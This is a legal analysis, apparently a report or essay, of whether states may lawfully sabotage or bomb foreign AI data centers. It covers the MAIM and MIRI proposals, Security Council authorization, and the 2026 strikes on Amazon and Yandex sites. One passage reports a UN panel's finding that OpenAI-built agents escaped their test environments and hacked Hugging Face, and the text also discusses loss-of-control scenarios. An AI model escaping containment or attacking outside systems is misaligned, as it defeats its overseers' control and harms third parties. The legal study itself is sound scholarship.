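Making chips fail more often, one of MAIM's covert steps, could count as force or not, depending on the damage. It resembles the delayed training run if the chips merely crash and restart, but Stuxnet if they wear out. Attacks on the power plants that supply a data center are more likely to count as force, since Poland gives permanent and significant damage to a power plant as an example of what may be force.

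Most states would then ask whether the destruction was grave enough to be an armed attack, which would entitle China to respond with force. The United States would find it hard to argue that it was not grave enough, since it does not itself distinguish armed attacks from other uses of force.

### Sovereignty and the rule against intervention

An operation that does not amount to force may still violate the host state's sovereignty, its exclusive authority over its own territory. It may also break the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other on matters each is free to decide for itself. Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania accept that a cyber operation below the level of force can breach either rule. Thailand took a similar position in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025).

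States disagree about when a cyber operation unlawfully violates another state's sovereignty. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that sovereignty was a fundamental principle but that he could not derive from it a specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. The US Defense Department's top lawyer took a similar position in 2020, arguing that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace is unlawful. France, by contrast, said in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems breaches French sovereignty. The African Union took the position in 2024 that any unauthorized access by a state to another state's computer systems is unlawful. Germany takes a middle position and would disregard negligible effects.

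The dispute matters most for the mildest sabotage. If the United States delayed the Chinese training run by a month, France would consider the operation a breach of sovereignty, while Britain would consider it a breach of international law only if it was also an intervention. Few states have openly adopted Britain's position. The first *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts could not agree whether planting malware that does no physical damage violates sovereignty.

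Unlawful intervention requires coercion. Without a treaty, each state may decide whether and how to develop AI, so sabotage meant to make China abandon a national AI program would fit the rule against intervention well. Secret sabotage fits less clearly, because if Chinese officials believe the training run simply failed, nobody has pressed them to change their policy. Australia's definition would still cover such an operation if it took control of a sovereign matter away from the government. If a private company owns the project and the government has no particular policy on it, the attacker could more plausibly deny interfering in the state's choices.

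On the British view, then, a secret and minor disruption of a private project might not break any rule of international law. It would also do little to strengthen MAIM as a deterrent unless rivals suspected sabotage.

### Countermeasures

If sabotage breaches China's sovereignty, the United States might call it a countermeasure against an earlier Chinese breach of international law. Countermeasures cannot involve force, so this excuse would not cover destroying the chips.

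The main obstacle to justifying milder sabotage is that China would usually have broken no rule, since neither treaties nor general international law limit the size of AI training runs. The United States could still refuse to sell China chips. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion, and it needs no justification.

One possible earlier breach is of the duty not to let activities on one's territory harm other states. The International Court recognized this duty for environmental harm in its 1996 opinion, and a government might try to extend it to dangerous AI. However, under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. Sabotage before the disaster would therefore come too early to be a countermeasure, unless the host state had taken no precautions at all, in which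 case it might already have broken a separate duty of care.

A treaty capping training runs would supply the missing rule if China joined it, and the other parties could point to a breach if China then exceeded the cap. They would also have to show that the breach injured them, because the law is unsettled on whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Roscini doubts that Iran's alleged breaches of the NPT injured the United States. Parties to a treaty limiting weapons often hold back because the others do. But the NPT's nuclear-armed members never promised to do without nuclear weapons, so their own position would not change if Iran broke that promise. Israel had an even weaker claim because it was not a party to the NPT.

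If every party to an AI treaty accepts the same cap, one party's breach threatens the bargain for all of them, so each has a good claim to be injured. But if the treaty exempts the leading developers, as the NPT exempts the nuclear powers, those developers may have no right to take countermeasures against a party that breaches it.

Countermeasures also come with conditions that suit secret operations badly:

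- The injured state must first call on the other to comply.
- It must give notice that it intends to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may skip this step in urgent cases.
- The effects should be reversible as far as possible.
- The harm must be proportionate to the injury.

Roscini thinks notice is probably unrealistic for cyber operations, because a warned state can strengthen its defenses. But he points out that the notice need not reveal the measure or its timing. Delaying a training run fits the third condition better than permanently destroying a model.

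Sabotage could also harm other countries, because large data centers often serve foreign customers. A countermeasure against China does not excuse a breach of Japan's rights. Stuxnet spread well beyond Natanz, and Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, considers such spread foreseeable and the state behind the operation responsible for it. The International Law Commission also warns that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if the United States sabotaged a run that turned out to be below the cap, only the United States would have broken the law.

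### The plea of necessity

Necessity is a more promising excuse where no treaty exists, because it does not require an earlier breach by the target. The UN General Assembly attached the Commission's articles to a resolution in 2001. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity only if the act is "the only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

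The Commission's best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to stop the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The case has some appeal as a precedent for AI because the danger came from an accident rather than an enemy. But Britain destroyed an abandoned ship at sea, which is very different from attacking a working installation in another country.

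Necessity can also cover somewhat more distant threats than self-defense can. In a 1997 judgment on a dam project on the Danube, the International Court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if its distance made it no less certain. Hungary had stopped work on the project because it feared environmental damage. The Court rejected its plea because it found that the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The Commission requires the evidence reasonably available at the time to clearly establish the peril, though not with complete certainty. Expert disagreement about whether a particular training run would end in catastrophe would make this hard to show.

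The United States would face two more problems in pleading necessity in the Chinese example. Sabotage is not the only way to avert the peril if talks, inspections or joint tests might work, even if slower and more expensive. The United States also has leading AI projects, so if China was taking risks because it feared falling behind, Washington would have contributed to the danger. A country with no frontier AI industry could plead necessity more convincingly, though it would probably be less able to carry out the sabotage.

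Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. A state therefore cannot plead necessity for bombing a data center if the raid falls within the peremptory core of the ban on force. It could argue that a cyber operation that destroys a modest number of chips is limited enough to fall outside that core. Brazil would reject this argument because it regards the whole ban as peremptory, with self-defense and Security Council authorization as the only exceptions.

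The plea of necessity is therefore most likely to be available where sabotage breaches only sovereignty or the rule against intervention. It might cover a short interruption of a training run if a well-documented disaster was imminent and the host state had refused every other solution. The state responsible would have to admit what it had done, and Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility leaves open whether it would owe compensation for the losses.

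### Threatening to strike

MAIM is meant to work through fear of sabotage, so ideally no sabotage occurs. A threat to delay a training run or steal a model's files is not a threat of force, although it may be unlawful coercion. A threat to bomb a data center or destroy its chips falls under Article 2(4), even if no attack follows.

The leading statement of the law comes from the International Court of Justice, which said in 1996 that a threat of force is illegal if the force itself would be illegal "for whatever reason". For example, the Court said that a state may not threaten force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A demand to stop training AI could easily fit that description.

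Suppose the United States declares that it will destroy any foreign data center that begins a training run above a stated size. Beginning such a run is not an armed attack, so the United States would be threatening force in many cases where self-defense would not allow it. Under the Court's reasoning, the declaration would be unlawful from the day it was made. A promise to strike a data center only if a state was using it to carry out an armed attack could be lawful, but it would not deter anyone from training a model. If a treaty party had consented to strikes in advance, the lawfulness of threatening it would depend on whether that consent was valid.

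The United States might answer that the policy is addressed to the whole world and threatens no state in particular. Finland, discussing threats of cyberattack, says that a threat must be sufficiently precise and directed against another state. Japan describes a threat of force as a state indicating that it intends to use force unless another state accepts its demands. A general declaration might not meet Finland's test at first, but it would become much more specific once American officials repeated it to a country building a large cluster. Yudkowsky's proposed message to North Korea, to shut down its data center or lose it, would meet both descriptions immediately.

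This is a particular difficulty for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be "common knowledge". The more clearly a state explains when it would bomb a data center, the more clearly it makes a threat of force. Merely having the missiles or hacking tools is not necessarily a threat. The Court said that whether possessing nuclear weapons is a threat depends on the particular use a state has in mind.

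Defenders of such a policy can reply that states have lived with deterrent threats for decades. In his dissent from the 1996 opinion, Judge Stephen Schwebel wrote that the threat to use nuclear weapons is inherent in deterrence, which all five permanent members of the Security Council practiced. The Court declined to rule on the "policy of deterrence". American presidents have also said for years that "all options" were on the table for Iran's nuclear program, with few legal consequences.

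The legal scholar Romana Sadurska argued in 1988 that states treat threats as a lesser wrong than force. In her view, they accept some threats that protect a state's security or vindicate a right, even where force would be unlawful. Roscini considers whether cyberattacks might receive similar leniency, since they can delay a weapons program without killing anyone. He concludes that current law does not support this, because the Court's 1996 opinion contradicts Sadurska and states generally judge threats by the same standard as force.

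Nuclear deterrence is also an imperfect comparison. A nuclear power usually threatens to respond to an attack, which can be lawful self-defense, while a state following MAIM would threaten to respond to research. The warnings to Iran are a closer match, and they suggest that a government can keep its warnings vague and face few consequences. But states that do not object to a vague warning have not agreed that it is lawful, and they may react differently to a published policy with a numerical limit and a promise to bomb.

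An explicit threat could also entitle the threatened state to take countermeasures. If the United States unlawfully threatened to bomb a Chinese data center, it would have committed the first breach, and China could respond with measures short of force, which might include a proportionate cyber operation against American computers.

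## Whether the Security Council could authorize a strike

Security Council authorization would give a state a legal basis before it struck, whereas a state that pleads self-defense or necessity has to persuade other governments afterward. The state would not need to show that an attack was imminent, that the host state had broken a rule, or that the host had consented. The host and its allies would also have no right to strike back, because self-defense does not extend to resisting a lawful operation. Authorization is therefore the firmest legal basis for bombing a data center. It is also the hardest to get, because any of the five permanent members can veto it, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI.

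### What the Council can treat as a threat

The UN Charter lets the Council respond to a "threat to the peace" but does not define the phrase. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, describes identifying such a threat as a fundamentally political decision rather than a strictly legal one. The Council has found threats to the peace where no attack had occurred.

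In September 2014, the Security Council unanimously declared in Resolution 2177 that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, even though no state had caused the outbreak or broken a treaty. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose sanctions or authorize force. It only urged governments to send medical help and lift travel restrictions. In 2020 it used weaker wording for COVID-19, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace. The Ebola resolution is good evidence of how broadly the Council can define a threat to peace, but much weaker evidence of when members would agree to use force.

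Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, is a closer precedent for AI. Investigators had recently exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council, this time acting under Chapter VII, declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace. It ordered every state to pass laws against private groups acquiring such weapons and to control the materials needed to make them.

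Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. India, Israel and Pakistan therefore had to comply with Resolution 1540 although they had never joined the NPT. The Council could impose a limit on AI training in the same way, and the limit would bind countries that had refused to sign an AI treaty.

Critics of Resolution 1540 included India, which was not on the Council at the time and warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. A similar resolution on AI might provoke more opposition. Resolution 1540 mainly concerns terrorists and smugglers, so a duty to stop private companies from exceeding a training cap would be a fairly natural extension, but a cap on governments' own projects would go considerably further.

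Resolution 1540 did not authorize force. Britain told the Council during the negotiations that any enforcement action would need a new decision. The Council has never authorized force solely to stop a state from developing a technology. When it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006, it specified that it was acting under Article 41, which covers only measures short of force.

### From a finding to an authorization

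Suppose Indonesia, which has no alliance with any permanent member, has left an AI treaty and is training a model far above the treaty's limit. Another state, or an agency like the IAEA, brings the matter to the Council. Nine of the 15 members can put it on the agenda, and no permanent member can veto this because the vote is procedural.

The Council would then have to decide under Article 39 that the training run threatens the peace. It could order Indonesia to pause the run and admit inspectors, as a provisional measure under Article 40. If Indonesia refused, the Council could ban chip exports to it under Article 41, which also mentions interrupting "means of communication". Security Council Report notes that some lawyers think those words cover digital networks, so the Council might be able to order other countries to disconnect the data center.

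The Security Council can authorize force under Article 42 of the UN Charter. The Charter's drafters expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal, but states never concluded the necessary agreements. The Council instead authorizes willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means". Article 42 refers to action by air, sea or land, although on a broader reading the Council could also authorize cyber operations. A resolution authorizing such operations would settle most of the disputes about sovereignty and countermeasures that sabotage raises.

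The Council can take all these steps in one resolution if it has the votes. Because a resolution needs nine votes, seven members can block it by voting against it or abstaining, even if all five permanent members support it. The Charter sets no standard of proof. On March 11, 2004, the day bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Council unanimously blamed the Basque group ETA for the attack, which Islamist extremists had carried out.

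Speed might be less of a problem than it was in the nuclear cases. In 2011 the Council authorized force in Libya about a month after the uprising began, which is fast enough to interrupt a training run that lasts several months. The resolution passed with ten votes in favor and five abstentions, with Russia and China among those abstaining. It allowed states to protect civilians, but NATO kept bombing until rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Russia and China complained that this exceeded the mandate. They would probably insist on much tighter wording for a data center. A resolution could name the site, limit the operation to disabling the chips, and expire after a few weeks.

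### The veto

The United States and China could each veto a resolution authorizing a strike on their own data centers. Article 27 requires a state involved in a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on decisions under Chapter VII, which include authorizing force. In the earlier example of a training run in Texas, the United States could block any Council response even if China presented flawless evidence that the model was meant to disable China's nuclear forces.

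Britain, France and Russia can also veto a strike. All the permanent members protect other states as well as themselves. If an American company ran the data center in a Gulf monarchy, Washington would almost certainly veto a strike on it. A strike on North Korea, the rogue developer in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, could also be hard to authorize. The Council sanctioned North Korea repeatedly and unanimously between 2006 and 2017, but Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and two years later Russia signed a mutual defense treaty with North Korea. An agreement between the United States and China to strike would not be enough if Russia objected.

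The Council could therefore conceivably authorize a strike only against a state like Indonesia in the example, with enough money and chips to build a frontier model but no permanent member willing to protect it. Few such states exist. The resolution would also need votes from elected members, who might hesitate to authorize bombing a developing country for doing what the United States and China were doing themselves, even though no legal rule requires the Council to treat like cases alike.

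The General Assembly offers a partial way around a veto. In its 1950 resolution *Uniting for Peace*, it claimed the power to recommend collective measures, including armed force, when the Council fails to act. Such a recommendation is not binding, and lawyers disagree about whether it could make an otherwise unlawful strike lawful. The recommendation would also need a two-thirds majority, which would be hard to get against either leading AI power.

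### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has discussed AI often but decided very little. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings on technology between late 2016 and the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal. In October 2024 all 15 members agreed that scientific developments deserved more systematic attention where they affect peace and security, but their statement imposed no obligations.

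By September 2025 some governments were using more dramatic language. In a Council debate that month, speakers warned that misuse of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Britain said in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that superintelligence was "on the horizon". Russia questioned whether the Council should take up AI as a general theme at all. Only France, Denmark and Greece supported a joint statement on AI that Slovenia organized that December, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

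On September 23, 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, a UN scientific panel had just reported that AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

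Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the meeting that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and co-chair of the UN panel, called the dangers "real and imminent". Bengio's testimony could support a finding under Article 39.

The permanent members disagreed about what to do next. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xinhua reported that Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. China's ambassador favored shared governance and warned against "digital hegemony" by major powers (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Liberia, an elected member, argued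 that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council".

None of these governments proposed declaring a training run a threat to the peace, let alone bombing one. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* calls the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "underdeveloped" and says the permanent members do not agree even on creating a new Council body or agenda item for AI. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the time of the September meeting, so they can cooperate on some risks. But a government that rejects global governance of AI would have to change its policy a great deal before voting for military enforcement.

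### Iraq and the claim of revived authority

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without a new Council authorization, relying on one given in 1990 after Iraq occupied Kuwait. A government that could not get the Council's approval to strike a data center might similarly claim that an earlier resolution authorized the strike.

The original authorization, Resolution 678 of November 1990, allowed states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to enforce the Council's demand that Iraq withdraw, and "to restore international peace and security in the area". An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early the next year. In April 1991 the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and any effort to build nuclear weapons. A new body, the UN Special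 Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect Iraq and supervise the destruction of the weapons, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear program.

Despite Iraqi obstruction, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and helped uncover a biological weapons program that Iraq had denied having. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating, and the Council condemned this as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687. In December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox, claiming that earlier Council resolutions authorized the strikes. Russia and China objected strongly. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and inspections did not resume for almost four years.

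Press reports in early 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq. This would worry any government considering whether to admit AI inspectors, especially since the MIRI draft would pass everything its technical body learned to the United States and China.

In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The resolution found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it "a final opportunity to comply", and warned of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported further obstruction, the Council would meet to consider the situation. The American ambassador told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" for force, but also that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought another resolution to clear the way for war. They abandoned it in March 2003,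 when France was threatening a veto and they had not secured the nine votes needed to pass it.

Lord Goldsmith argued for Britain that invading Iraq was legal because the ceasefire had only suspended the authority to use force under Resolution 678, and Iraq's material breach revived that authority by removing the basis of the ceasefire. The argument had some support in practice. When the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq in January 1993 after earlier violations, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said that they had a mandate under Resolution 678. Supporters could also point out that the Council itself had declared the breach in 2002.

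Most states and international lawyers rejected this reasoning. The Council had authorized force to free Kuwait, and the coalition had done that. The 1991 ceasefire was between Iraq and the Council, and the Council had reserved for itself any further steps needed to implement it. The members had also agreed in 2002 to meet again if Iraq obstructed inspections, which would have made little sense if each of them was already free to invade. When China, France and Russia voted for Resolution 1441, they said in a joint statement that the resolution excluded any automatic use of force.

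In confidential advice on March 7, 2003, Goldsmith wrote that a new resolution would be the safest legal course and that a court might well reject the revival argument. He also noted that the United States thought individual states could judge for themselves whether Iraq was in breach, and that he knew of no other state that agreed. His short public statement ten days later left out these doubts. A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 2010 that the invasion lacked an adequate mandate in international law.

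The revival argument would also make authorizations very hard to end, because a permanent member could veto any attempt to repeal one. The veto would then protect a single state's right to use force instead of restraining it. If the Council authorized a strike on one data center without setting an expiry date, the attacker might cite the same resolution years later to strike a second.

A related argument treats the Council's failure to condemn an operation as approval. After NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999 without authorization, the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian draft resolution demanding an end to the bombing. Some lawyers saw this as implied consent. But members may vote against a condemnation for many reasons, and if the argument held, a permanent member could make its own attack lawful by vetoing any resolution that condemned it.

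In 2003, the United States and Britain could not persuade enough Security Council members that Iraq's suspected weapons of mass destruction justified war, and the weapons turned out not to exist. Intelligence about what a model will be able to do after training could be at least as uncertain. Having to convince nine governments might therefore prevent a serious mistake, but it might equally delay action against a real danger.

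### Why the MIRI draft's council cannot replace it

Scher and colleagues cite Desert Fox among the precedents for the MIRI draft. The legal claim behind Desert Fox was weak, but it began with a Council authorization, which a strike under the draft might not have. The draft also lets each party act on its own view of the evidence, which resembles the American position that Goldsmith thought no other state shared.

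The draft's Executive Council could recommend a strike, but its recommendation would not count as Security Council authorization. If the Executive Council is a regional agency, Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids it to take enforcement action without the Security Council's approval. If it is a global body, the Charter gives it no enforcement powers.

The Executive Council could still make Security Council authorization easier to get. If the United States and China, its first members, had already agreed that a cluster in a third state was dangerous, that would remove two of the five possible vetoes. The two countries would still have to win the support of Britain, France and Russia, or at least keep them from vetoing, and find enough votes among the elected members.

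### What would change the picture

The Security Council could adopt a standing resolution when an AI treaty enters into force. The most modest version would follow Resolution 1540 and require all states to stop anyone on their territory from exceeding the treaty's training limits. This would bind non-parties to the treaty's main rule. The resolution would not permit a strike, but later disputes would concern a clear breach of an existing order, and the Council could move to sanctions or force without first debating whether AI fell within its mandate.

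The Council could also arrange for sanctions to begin without a new vote in favor of them. It did this in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant in the agreement complained of serious noncompliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China called the procedure invalid, so states can dispute whether even a carefully drafted mechanism has taken effect.

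An advance authorization of force would be a much larger step. The nearest example is from 2008, when the Council authorized states to enter Somali waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates for an initial six months. The Council renewed the authorization repeatedly until it lapsed in March 2022. Somalia's government had agreed to the operations, so they were far less contentious than bombing a data center in an unwilling state would be. But the regular renewals are a useful model, because any permanent member could end the authorization by vetoing its renewal.

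Drafters would have to avoid the ambiguities of the Iraq resolutions by specifying which states could act, what they could destroy, and who would decide that a breach had occurred. If an inspection agency made that decision, an attacker could not rely on its own intelligence alone. The permanent members would be unlikely to accept a resolution that applied to them. They might accept one that covered only other states, but those states would then have good reason to oppose it.

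A disaster could change Council members' votes faster than states could negotiate a treaty. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Council unanimously ordered all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, obligations that governments had been slow to accept by treaty. An AI accident that killed people in several countries might produce similar agreement, though the Council would probably begin by imposing controls on developers rather than authorizing a strike.

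## Whether a data center would be a lawful target

Even a strike authorized by the Security Council would have to comply with the law of armed conflict. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, explains that this law binds aggressor and victim equally, so a good reason for fighting does not make more targets lawful. The law would apply from the first missile, even if the two countries had previously been at peace.

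The wartime rules on targets might not apply to a strike that the host state has validly agreed to. If Brazil asked the United States to destroy a hidden cluster, for example, the two countries would not be fighting each other. Human rights law would apply, and it restricts the killing of bystanders much more tightly. If Brazil had consented only in a treaty signed years before and objected when the strike came, the validity of its earlier consent would also affect which rules the pilots had to follow.

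### What counts as a military objective

In an armed conflict, a state may attack military objectives but not civilian objects, which are all other objects. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective by two conditions. The object must, by its nature, location, purpose or use, "make an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) stresses that civilian infrastructure becomes a target only when it meets both conditions. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

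For a data center, the important words are "use", meaning what it does now, and "purpose", meaning what someone intends it to do later. According to Just Security, an effective contribution is fairly easy to show, because storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would each be enough. A definite advantage is harder to show because it must be concrete and not speculative, although under the US Defense Department's manual it need not be immediate. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that the data center is civilian.

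A cloud company's contract with an army does not make all the company's buildings lawful targets, because each building attacked must itself serve the military. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* similarly argues, about Ukraine's strikes on a Russian online retailer's warehouses, that a shared owner does not turn separate warehouses into one target. A government therefore could not lawfully bomb all of an AI company's clusters just because one of them served an army.

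### A commercial cluster with no military use

Suppose a company in a country at peace is training a general-purpose model on a computing cluster, and the country's armed forces neither use the cluster nor plan to use the model. The cluster is a civilian object because there is no military action for it to contribute to.

The best argument for treating a data center as a lawful target relies on the word "purpose", which covers intended future use. An arms factory is a military objective even before its weapons reach the front. If superintelligence would be as useful to armies as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the same reasoning applies to the cluster, whatever the company says it is for. The argument is strongest when there is evidence of an intended military use, such as the leaked documents in the Texas example, which show that the American government planned to use the model against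 China's nuclear forces. Destroying the cluster would prevent that use.

The objection is that an intended military use differs from a possible one. Just Security would require that armed forces be using the data center or be almost certain to use it. If possible future usefulness to an army were enough, steel mills and university physics departments would also qualify, and hardly any civilian industry would be safe from attack. The objection seems right in the ordinary case, where nobody has decided to use the model for war. The MIRI draft's presumption that an unauthorized developer intends to build superintelligence would not help justify a strike, because the law of armed conflict presumes instead that the site is civilian.

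The fear of losing control fits the definition even less well. An AI that escaped its developers and killed people everywhere would not be contributing to the host state's military action, and preventing a disaster is not a military advantage in the usual sense. An AI that does not exist yet is also not fighting anyone, though a supporter of strikes could argue that it would be an enemy in all but name and that the drafters of 1977 never imagined one. States also could not agree by treaty that every cluster above a certain size is a military objective, because the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the basic rules of humanitarian law.

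The United States reads the definition more broadly than most, counting objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Many lawyers and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reject this position. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) discusses the dispute over Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. On the American view, an AI company that earned a large share of a state's income might be a target, but only if that state were at war.

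### A cluster shared with armed forces

Many leading AI developers also have military customers. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and Just Security presumes that this relied on Amazon data centers somewhere.

The prevailing view is that a whole building becomes a military objective once an army runs its targeting software there. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* would instead assess the building and its support systems, the servers, and the data separately. The difference matters more for cyberattacks than for airstrikes, because a missile cannot single out one rack of servers. Backups elsewhere do not change the building's status, though they reduce what the attacker gains by destroying it.

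Training military AI also counts as a military use of a data center, but only while the training is under way. According to Just Security, a data center does not remain a target because somebody once trained a military model there. A state could no longer justify an attack on this ground once the finished model had been moved elsewhere.

Military use could also give an attacker a legal ground for striking that has little to do with its real motive. Suppose 2% of a cluster's chips process satellite images for the host's army while the other 98% train the model that worries a rival. In a war, the rival could treat the cluster as a military objective. But the only clear military advantage it could weigh against the harm to civilians would be ending the satellite work. Whether it could also count the benefit of stopping the training run depends on the same argument about future use.

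### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. The attack caused a fire and power cuts, and firefighting did further damage. Soon afterwards, a drone that landed nearby apparently damaged a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Six months later, Amazon told customers that it could not restore some of the data, according to Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026).

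Iranian state television said that the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. This reverses the required order, since an attacker must identify a target's role before striking. No public evidence shows that any army was using the three sites. The United States generally requires its military cloud data to stay on American soil or on its bases.

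Lawyers have judged the strikes differently. Just Security concludes that they were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that the public facts do not allow a final verdict. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes. They also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. They think those strikes may also have been unlawful, but had too little information to decide. Georgia Tech reports that a missile hit a data center of the state-owned Bank Sepah on March 11. Another of the Tehran sites reportedly had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. Such links would justify an attack better than state ownership of a bank would.

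The Gulf strikes are evidence that cheap drones can put a modern data center out of action for months. They offer little guidance on whether training a dangerous model could make a data center a lawful target, because Iran alleged that the sites were already helping its enemies.

### Russia, Ukraine and Yandex

In late September 2026, Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centers. One on September 26 shut down a site in Kyiv and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Russia's defense ministry said the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. It later said two of them supplied Ukrainian troops with high-speed internet (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). If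 Russia's account is true of the sites it hit, either use would be an effective contribution to military action.

Ukrainian drones struck three large data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's biggest technology company, between October 8 and 11. The one at Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training neural networks, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. KSL's wire story *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* described a later strike as part of a series that appeared to target Russia's plans to develop AI.

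Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers are the closest precedents so far for those in the MIRI and MAIM proposals. Kyiv called them retaliation, however, and did not say that it feared what Yandex's models might become. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places them in a wider campaign against Russia's economy. Neither reason makes a data center a military objective. Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and economic damage alone would not be enough even on the American view. Ukraine would need to point to a military use at each site.

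Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examined both governments' justifications in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*. ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, reports that they found Ukraine had not confirmed any military use, and that its strikes may therefore have been unlawful. The outlet had an obvious reason to single out their criticism of Ukraine.

### Hospitals and banks on the same servers

Even when a data center is a military objective, the attacker must consider the civilians who depend on it and the technicians inside, who are normally civilians too. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm, for example by striking at night or using a smaller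 weapon.

States disagree about whether harm to civilian servers in a shared building counts when judging if an attack is proportionate. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and don't count that harm. The ICRC would count it. If an army rented a tenth of a data center and banks rented the rest, an American commander could ignore the destruction of the banks' servers, while a commander following the ICRC's view would have to weigh it against the military advantage of the strike.

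Under both approaches, physical harm that follows from the loss of a service counts if the attacker could have foreseen it. The death of a hospital patient whose doctors cannot open her records would count, but a customer's inability to check his bank balance would not, unless the outage lasted so long that people went hungry. The Yandex strikes inconvenienced users of taxi apps, but they also disrupted glucose monitors, on which a diabetic's safety may depend. Such effects are hard to foresee because data center operators rarely disclose their customers.

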